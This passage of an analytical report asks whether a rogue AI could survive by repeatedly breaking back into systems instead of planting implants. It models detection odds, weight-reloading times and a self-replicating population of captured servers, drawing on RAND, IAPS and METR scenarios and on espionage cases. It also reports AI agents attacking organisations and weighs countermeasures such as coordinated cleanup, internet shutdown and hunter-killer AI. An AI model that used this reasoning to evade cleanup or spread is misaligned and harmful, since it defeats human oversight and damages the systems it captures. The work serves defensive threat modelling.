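An intruder that stayed for 122 days, the median for an espionage group, and then waited a year to return would control its target about 25% of the time. If it returned within a week, it would have control 95% of the time. It is not clear why the hackers waited a year. AI could remove most of the wait if they needed the time to develop new tools, but a faster exploit would not help if they were waiting for the owner to stop looking so carefully.

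### Whether coming back got harder

The gaps between new flaws in Sophos's products give a rough estimate of the growth factor g from the earlier models. If each gap were a return time, the rise from two months to six over four gaps would mean that g was about 1.4, high enough to ruin a strategy of re-entry within a few years. But the longest gap came third, several groups took part, and a gap in the record can hide unnoticed attacks. Attackers were already using the March 2022 flaw when a researcher reported it. The fall in victims per wave is better evidence that the attackers' position got worse.

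Much of Sophos's advantage came from seeing attacks before they happened, and the NSA had the same advantage at the State Department. Schneier (2017), in *Incident Response as "Hand-to-Hand Combat"*, quotes a Washington Post account in which Ledgett says that the NSA could watch the attackers preparing new tools. A Western ally had first alerted the NSA to the break-in, after hacking the Russians' computers and the security cameras in their workplace.

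Few organisations could do any of this. Sophos could watch the attackers because it made the product and they had practised on firewalls that reported to it. A manufacturer could not watch an AI develop exploits on an isolated copy of its product, as the models did in most of the laboratory tests, though whoever runs the machines the AI works from might still be able to see it.

Faster fixes helped greatly against the flaw they repaired but did little against the next one. Sophos and Barracuda each patched their customers' devices within days, much faster than most owners patch their own software, but Sophos's attackers found another flaw in only about two months. McKerchar thinks firewall owners should no longer be able to refuse automatic fixes or keep using devices too old to receive them. This would end repeat intrusions like those of 2023, which worked only on older software.

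Defenders also closed some routes entirely. The State Department disabled remote access to email, which inconvenienced every employee who travelled or worked from home. Changing the keys on a SharePoint server stops anyone from getting back in with a copy of the old ones, whatever their skill. An owner who did this after every eviction would force the intruder to use a fresh exploit each time, a far harder test than intruders faced in most of the cases here.

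There is as much evidence that owners don't remove intruders completely. The State Department's first shutdown failed to remove the intruders, and the two fixes for Barracuda's devices left the attackers' implants working. In both cases a complete cleanup would have meant stopping a service that people needed, or replacing hardware. Owners under this pressure often try the less disruptive remedy first, and an intruder that keeps coming back may face the same incomplete cleanup several times.

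Slow response is another weakness. DIVD detected the AI agents that attacked it in September 2026 within minutes but took 19 hours to respond. The PaperCut attacker's slowest network takeover took 144 minutes, and at that pace an intruder could have carried out almost eight takeovers in 19 hours. If an owner notices a return within minutes but acts the next day, monitoring shortens the intruder's stay but doesn't prevent the damage a quick intruder can do.

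Defenders plausibly get tired, but none of these cases measures this. The fight that Ledgett described took about 24 hours of continuous work by some of the best defenders in the world. An intruder that stayed 14 days and returned within a day would force about 24 such fights a year. The NSA could perhaps staff that, but a hospital could not. Human attackers would tire too, while an AI could keep going as long as it had enough computing power. This may be the most important way in which the old cases understate the problem. But defenders can also use AI, and in the practice networks described earlier, an AI defender sometimes stopped an AI attacker completely.

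### Why groups with zero-days still plant implants

The main evidence against the idea that re-entry could replace persistence is still the "extreme persistence" that Kutscher reports among espionage groups, including some with zero-days. One such group, UNC6201, used a zero-day in a Dell backup product. Implants such as Brickstorm routinely survive standard cleanups. UNC4841 similarly maintained persistence at Barracuda's customers, and the groups attacking Sophos were building a bootkit while they had a supply of new flaws.

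The simplest explanation is that exploits are scarce. When Barracuda patched its flaw, UNC4841 had several backdoors ready but apparently no replacement exploit. This makes sense if building a backdoor for a device it already controlled took less work than finding another way in. Scarcity would no longer be a reason for products in which an AI can reliably find and exploit flaws, but it would still apply to well-defended products, because the best models still fail on most such targets in the independent tests.

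Fear of detection is a separate reason, and having exploits that are easy to replace would remove only part of it. The owner would still learn that somebody is trying to get in, and might then disconnect the system, replace it or move what the intruder wanted.

Suppose an intruder breaks in again every month, with a 10% chance each time that the owner notices. The intruder has a 28% chance of going unnoticed for a year. An intruder who instead relies on an implant with a 2% chance of discovery each month has a 78% chance. Reducing the price of an exploit from $100,000 to $2,000 doesn't change either intruder's chance of going unnoticed. Better stealth would improve both, but evasion tests so far show much less progress in stealth than in exploit-writing.

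Many espionage operations also need continuity. Kutscher describes intruders who collect passwords and sensitive data with the built-in packet-capture functions of network devices, which copy traffic as it passes. An intruder who is absent for a week misses that week's traffic and cannot recover it. An intruder who steals stored emails, however, can often return after a month and take everything that arrived in between. Faster exploits would shorten the gaps, which might be enough for someone who reads stored mail but not for someone who needs to catch a password as an administrator types it.

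Groups like UNC4841 also use implants to keep access if they lose their original way in. When an owner throws away the device that the intruder came through, as Barracuda's customers did, an implant elsewhere in the network still works. Mandiant warned that the group could move from the email gateway to other machines, and told victims to search the rest of their networks. An intruder who relied only on an exploit for the old device would need another for whatever the owner still exposes.

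AI would also make implants easier to make. The State Department's intruders got past defenders by slightly changing tools that investigators had blocked, and a language model could make such changes in minutes. If exploits and implants both become much easier to make, that alone gives an attacker no reason to switch from one to the other. A fast attacker can leave implants wherever they last, as the PaperCut attacker did, and break in again wherever they don't.

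The evidence for extreme persistence is somewhat one-sided because investigators look for implants and traces in logs, and can measure how long an intruder stayed only if something remains to be found. An intruder that broke in for an hour each month, copied some files and left nothing running would be much harder to notice. A victim that noticed one visit but kept logs for only 90 days would see three or four visits at most, and might record them as unrelated incidents. Operation Triangulation went undetected for about four years with spyware that disappeared whenever a phone restarted. Kutscher's figures therefore show that persistence is common among the espionage groups that Mandiant catches, but they are much weaker evidence that groups relying on re-entry are rare.

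## What a misaligned AI would need unbroken control for

Whether re-entry could replace persistence depends on what the AI wants a system for. An intruder that loses one and retakes it the next day still spends a day without it. That gap doesn't matter to a thief who has already copied the files, but it could ruin a plan that depends on keeping machinery running.

### What the scenarios assume

In some scenarios, a misaligned AI doesn't need control of any particular machine. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) mentions scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers over the internet and coordinates the copies. The paper cites METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025). Such an AI needs enough running copies and a way for them to communicate. It could get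 these through persistence, by re-entering machines it has lost or by capturing new ones. Assuming that it can copy itself gives no reason to expect one of these methods over the others.

Vermeer's own scenario is more extreme. The AI in it runs all over the world, affects physical as well as digital systems, and survives without people to maintain it. He assumes in passing that it can establish persistence. When he considers releasing other AI programs to fight it, he requires them to be able to establish persistence in new systems, and he thinks this would be practical because the rogue AI would presumably already have that ability.

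*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND crisis exercise in which players took the roles of senior US national security officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. The agents controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. Players wanted a plan to identify the compromised systems, track them and shut them down. If an AI relied on re-entry, the plan would also have to cover what happens when owners switch those systems back on.

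*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, comes closest to assuming re-entry. It concerns AI systems that could run cyber campaigns for weeks or months without human oversight, and it includes persistent access to well-defended networks among the abilities they would need. But IAPS also expects that such an AI might treat hijacked cloud accounts as expendable, working through dozens or hundreds at once and acquiring more as providers close some. It might also keep dormant copies of itself that start up when defenders destroy the active ones, though the places where it stored those copies would need to last.

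### How long a gap each goal tolerates

These scenarios involve at least five uses for captured systems. The gaps in the table are rough estimates based on what each use involves.

| Goal | Gap it tolerates | What the scenarios assume |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or money | Any length once the theft is complete | Persistence in long campaigns, with replaceable payment accounts (IAPS) |
| Relaying traffic | Any length on one device, minutes on all of them | Neither; a network of relays is enough (IAPS) |
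| Disrupting a service | Days between attacks, but none at a chosen moment | Neither; the agents spread widely (Smith and colleagues) |
| Running copies of itself | Hours or days on one machine, none on all of them | Copying across many machines (Vermeer, on METR and *AI 2027*); replacement and dormant copies (IAPS) |
| Operating physical equipment | Seconds to hours | Continuing control, which implies persistence (Smith and colleagues, Vermeer) |

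Gaps in access matter least for theft, because evicting the intruder doesn't recover data already copied. According to industry figures that IAPS cites, intruders take about three days from first access to confirmed data theft. An intruder evicted every two hours would need 36 visits to get that much time. It could still finish if each visit started where the last one stopped, but an owner who changed passwords or moved the files between visits would undo some of its progress.

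An AI that steals money needs a different kind of continuity, because banks and exchanges can freeze the money after the theft. IAPS considers money laundering the main constraint on an AI that steals. After North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, they laundered $160 million within 48 hours. They no longer needed access to Bybit, but they needed working accounts to move the money through.

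An AI that relays traffic through captured devices can switch to another device when it loses one, as the operators of the router botnets could. A dropped connection is a minor setback. If it loses all its relays at once, it has to stop or connect directly, which could show defenders where it is working from.

The share of time an intruder spends in control is a poor guide to the damage from disruption. Suppose an intruder needs a few minutes to wreck a service, the owner needs two days to restore it, and the intruder gets back in a day after that. The service is down for two days out of every three, although the intruder controls it for only minutes in each cycle. If the owner can restore it in two hours, it is down only 8% of the time. Good backups therefore reduce this damage more than quicker eviction does.

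Some plans need a system to fail on a particular day. The intruder from the earlier examples, which stays in for an average of 14 days and takes an average of one day to get back in, has a 93% chance of being in control on that day if it keeps breaking back in all year. Its chance is almost exactly the same if it starts trying only a week beforehand, provided that both times vary at random. It doesn't need the earlier access, and staying away until then gives the owner fewer chances to notice it.

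That works only if returns are quick. In the earlier example of an owner with ten exposed products, the average wait for a usable flaw was 7.5 days. An intruder that starts a week ahead then has a 50% chance of being in control on the planned day, and one that starts a month ahead has a 65% chance. Starting even earlier doesn't help, because the intruder may lose the system again before then. If the plan needs ten independent systems on the same day, a 65% chance for each gives about a 1% chance of having them all. An implant with the 2% monthly chance of discovery assumed earlier would still be there after a year 78% of the time, so it is the better choice for a plan like this.

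Gaps in control matter most when the AI wants to operate physical equipment. Sabotage may take only one short period of access, but a drone or robot arm needs a steady stream of commands, and a gap of a few seconds could stop or crash it. Larger systems can run unattended for longer, but their owners are on site and the AI may not be. During a one-hour gap, staff could unplug a pump's controller and run the pump by hand. Vermeer's AI would have to keep its own power and hardware running without human help, so it could hardly risk a gap that long.

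### Reloading a large model

An AI that runs copies of itself on captured machines has to copy itself back onto a machine after each cleanup, which means transferring far more data than ordinary malware does. A large language model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can fill about a terabyte. IAPS lists one downloadable model at 964 gigabytes, compared with about 3.6 megabytes for the WannaCry worm.

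A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit a second takes 8,000 seconds to carry it, or about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits a second it takes about 22 hours. If the intruder holds a machine for H hours, needs R hours to return and L hours to load the model, the model runs for this share of the time, provided that H is longer than L:

share of time running = (H − L) / (H + R)

The table assumes that the AI breaks back in within an hour.

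| Time held | Controls the machine | Runs the model at 1 gigabit a second | Runs the model at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 96% | 87% | 7% |
| 3 days | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| 14 days | 99.7% | 99% | 93% |

With Mandiant's median stay of 14 days, reloading hardly matters. It matters more in shorter stays. OpenAI's agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days in July 2026, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern*. Loading a terabyte at 100 megabits a second would use up over a third of that time. If the owner evicts the intruder every day, it has almost no running time at that speed. Better exploits wouldn't help much, because returning in a minute instead of an hour raises the share of time it can run only from 7.1% to 7.4%.

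An AI that loses 100 machines a day and reloads each one from its base has to send 100 terabytes a day, an average of more than nine gigabits per second. Copies could instead pass the weights to one another, or, if the model is publicly available, each machine could download it from an ordinary website. IAPS still expects the size of the files and the heavy use of AI chips to give defenders clearer signals than conventional malware does.

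These figures assume that the cleanup wipes the disk. If the owner only restarts the machine or changes its passwords, the weights may still be on the disk, and the AI can start again within minutes of regaining access.

A large model may also need several machines at once. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a common kind of AI server, has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a one-terabyte model needs two such servers and a five-terabyte model needs eight. If the AI holds each server 93% of the time and loses them independently, it holds two at once 87% of the time and eight at once 58% of the time. Spare servers would raise these shares, but a cluster's owner would probably clean all its servers together, including any spares.

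The AI could avoid most of this by running a smaller model on the captured machine, though smaller models are usually less capable. A compressed 20-gigabyte model on IAPS's list would load in about 27 minutes at 100 megabits a second. IAPS thinks that inside a victim's network an AI would more likely use a small program that collects information and carries out commands from a large model running elsewhere. Reloading a program of a few megabytes takes less than a second. That makes re-entering the target much more practical, but the large model still has to run on a machine that defenders haven't reached.

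### The operating base

An evicted intruder can return only if its operating base survives. For an AI, the base has to store the model, its exploits and its records of each target, and provide enough computing power to work on the next break-in. An AI that relies on re-entry therefore needs persistence at its base rather than on its targets.

IAPS estimates that a first base might need tens to hundreds of H100 chips or their equivalent, plus a similar number of ordinary virtual machines. The AI might rent this computing power, steal it or buy its own.

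An AI that rented computing power would be a customer, so it would need no implant, but it would need money and an identity the provider accepts. IAPS cites *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests in which AI agents could use cloud providers' systems but failed every identity check. Newer models may do better, and some marketplaces take cryptocurrency and check customers less, though they have much less capacity than the big providers. Stolen cloud accounts avoid the identity check, but a provider that notices a jump in usage can close them. An AI that owned its data centres would be the hardest to evict, but it would need people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might steal it or report it.

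There is a good reply to the claim that the base must persist, which is that the base can be a population of machines, none of which needs to last. Suppose the AI runs on several captured servers, each of which breaks into new ones until its owner cleans it. Call r the average number of servers that each one captures before it is lost. If r is below 1, the base eventually dies out. If r is above 1, and captures and cleanups happen independently at steady rates, a base that starts with n servers dies out with probability

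(1/r)ⁿ

When r is 1.5, a base of one server dies out 67% of the time, but a base of ten dies out only 2% of the time. When r is 1.1, a base of ten dies out 39% of the time, and a base of 100 almost never does. An AI could in principle survive this way for years even if no implant outlasts a cleanup.

Keeping r above 1 is difficult. Servers that can run a large model are much scarcer than home routers, and their owners are more likely to notice when somebody else is using them. The AI can't use a new server to capture others until the model has loaded on it. It also needs exploits that keep working against these better-defended machines. Even Raptor Train, which constantly replaced its routers, relied on rented servers to replace them.

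IAPS notes that defenders who seize a copy of the model could study it for weaknesses and design attacks against it. This might help them against all the other copies, whereas an intruder whose exploit is discovered loses one way in.

A population could also settle at a level where defenders remove copies about as fast as the AI makes them. In this outcome, which IAPS calls the "roaches of the internet", rogue AIs overrun poorly protected computing clusters, but constant pressure stops them from expanding. IAPS adds that even this may be implausible if there is little computing power to capture or if other AI agents compete for it. It treats sustained loss of control as a tail risk and expects early systems would probably fail to support themselves.

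### Cleaning up one at a time or all at once

The formula for the population's survival assumes that owners clean up independently, and they usually do. In the earlier example of 500 organisations that each clean up once a month, about 17 do so on a given day if the dates are spread evenly. The AI can attack those 17 from the other 483. It may also find passwords or trusted connections in the 483 that lead back into the 17, so a thorough cleanup at one organisation can fail because of a poor one at its supplier.

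If all 500 organisations clean up on the same day, the AI loses these footholds together, but it can recover if a few cleanups fail. If each cleanup works 95% of the time, 25 organisations remain compromised. If the AI then doubles its number of victims every week, it is back to 500 in a little over four weeks. Each cleanup would have to succeed 99.86% of the time for an even chance of removing the AI everywhere. A coordinated cleanup therefore helps most when owners use the weeks afterwards to patch the flaws and change the passwords that let the AI in.

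Defenders also have to remove the base, or the AI can start again from there. This would be hard to coordinate. IAPS says it would need cloud providers, police and governments with competing interests to act together across borders. Underground markets such as Silk Road have reappeared within months of a shutdown. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, the players did not know for about a week of game time that an AI was responsible, and the AI could have used that week to spread.

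Vermeer examines whether the United States could instead cut off the AI everywhere by shutting down the internet, and finds problems with each method:

- Large network operators could stop announcing the routes that tell traffic where to go. The US government would need control of nearly all of these operators at the same moment, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- The government could take over the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators are American, but stored copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
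- Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some.

Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. Copies already on captured servers could keep running offline, so owners would have to clean every machine before reconnecting it, or the surviving copies would start spreading again. Owners would also have to coordinate this work, and get patches and clean software, without the internet.

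Vermeer's most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. He estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. The pulse might not disable computers inside buildings, the detonations could provoke a nuclear war, and the AI might restore itself from backups. He concludes that this option may not be viable.

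Continuous deletion might eliminate a rogue AI that a single coordinated cleanup cannot. Vermeer considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread from machine to machine and delete the rogue one wherever it found it. In the population model, this would shorten the time that each copy survives. If it pushed r below 1, the rogue AI would die out without everyone having to act on the same day. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. The limits that keep such a hunter under human control might also make it too weak to eliminate the rogue AI.
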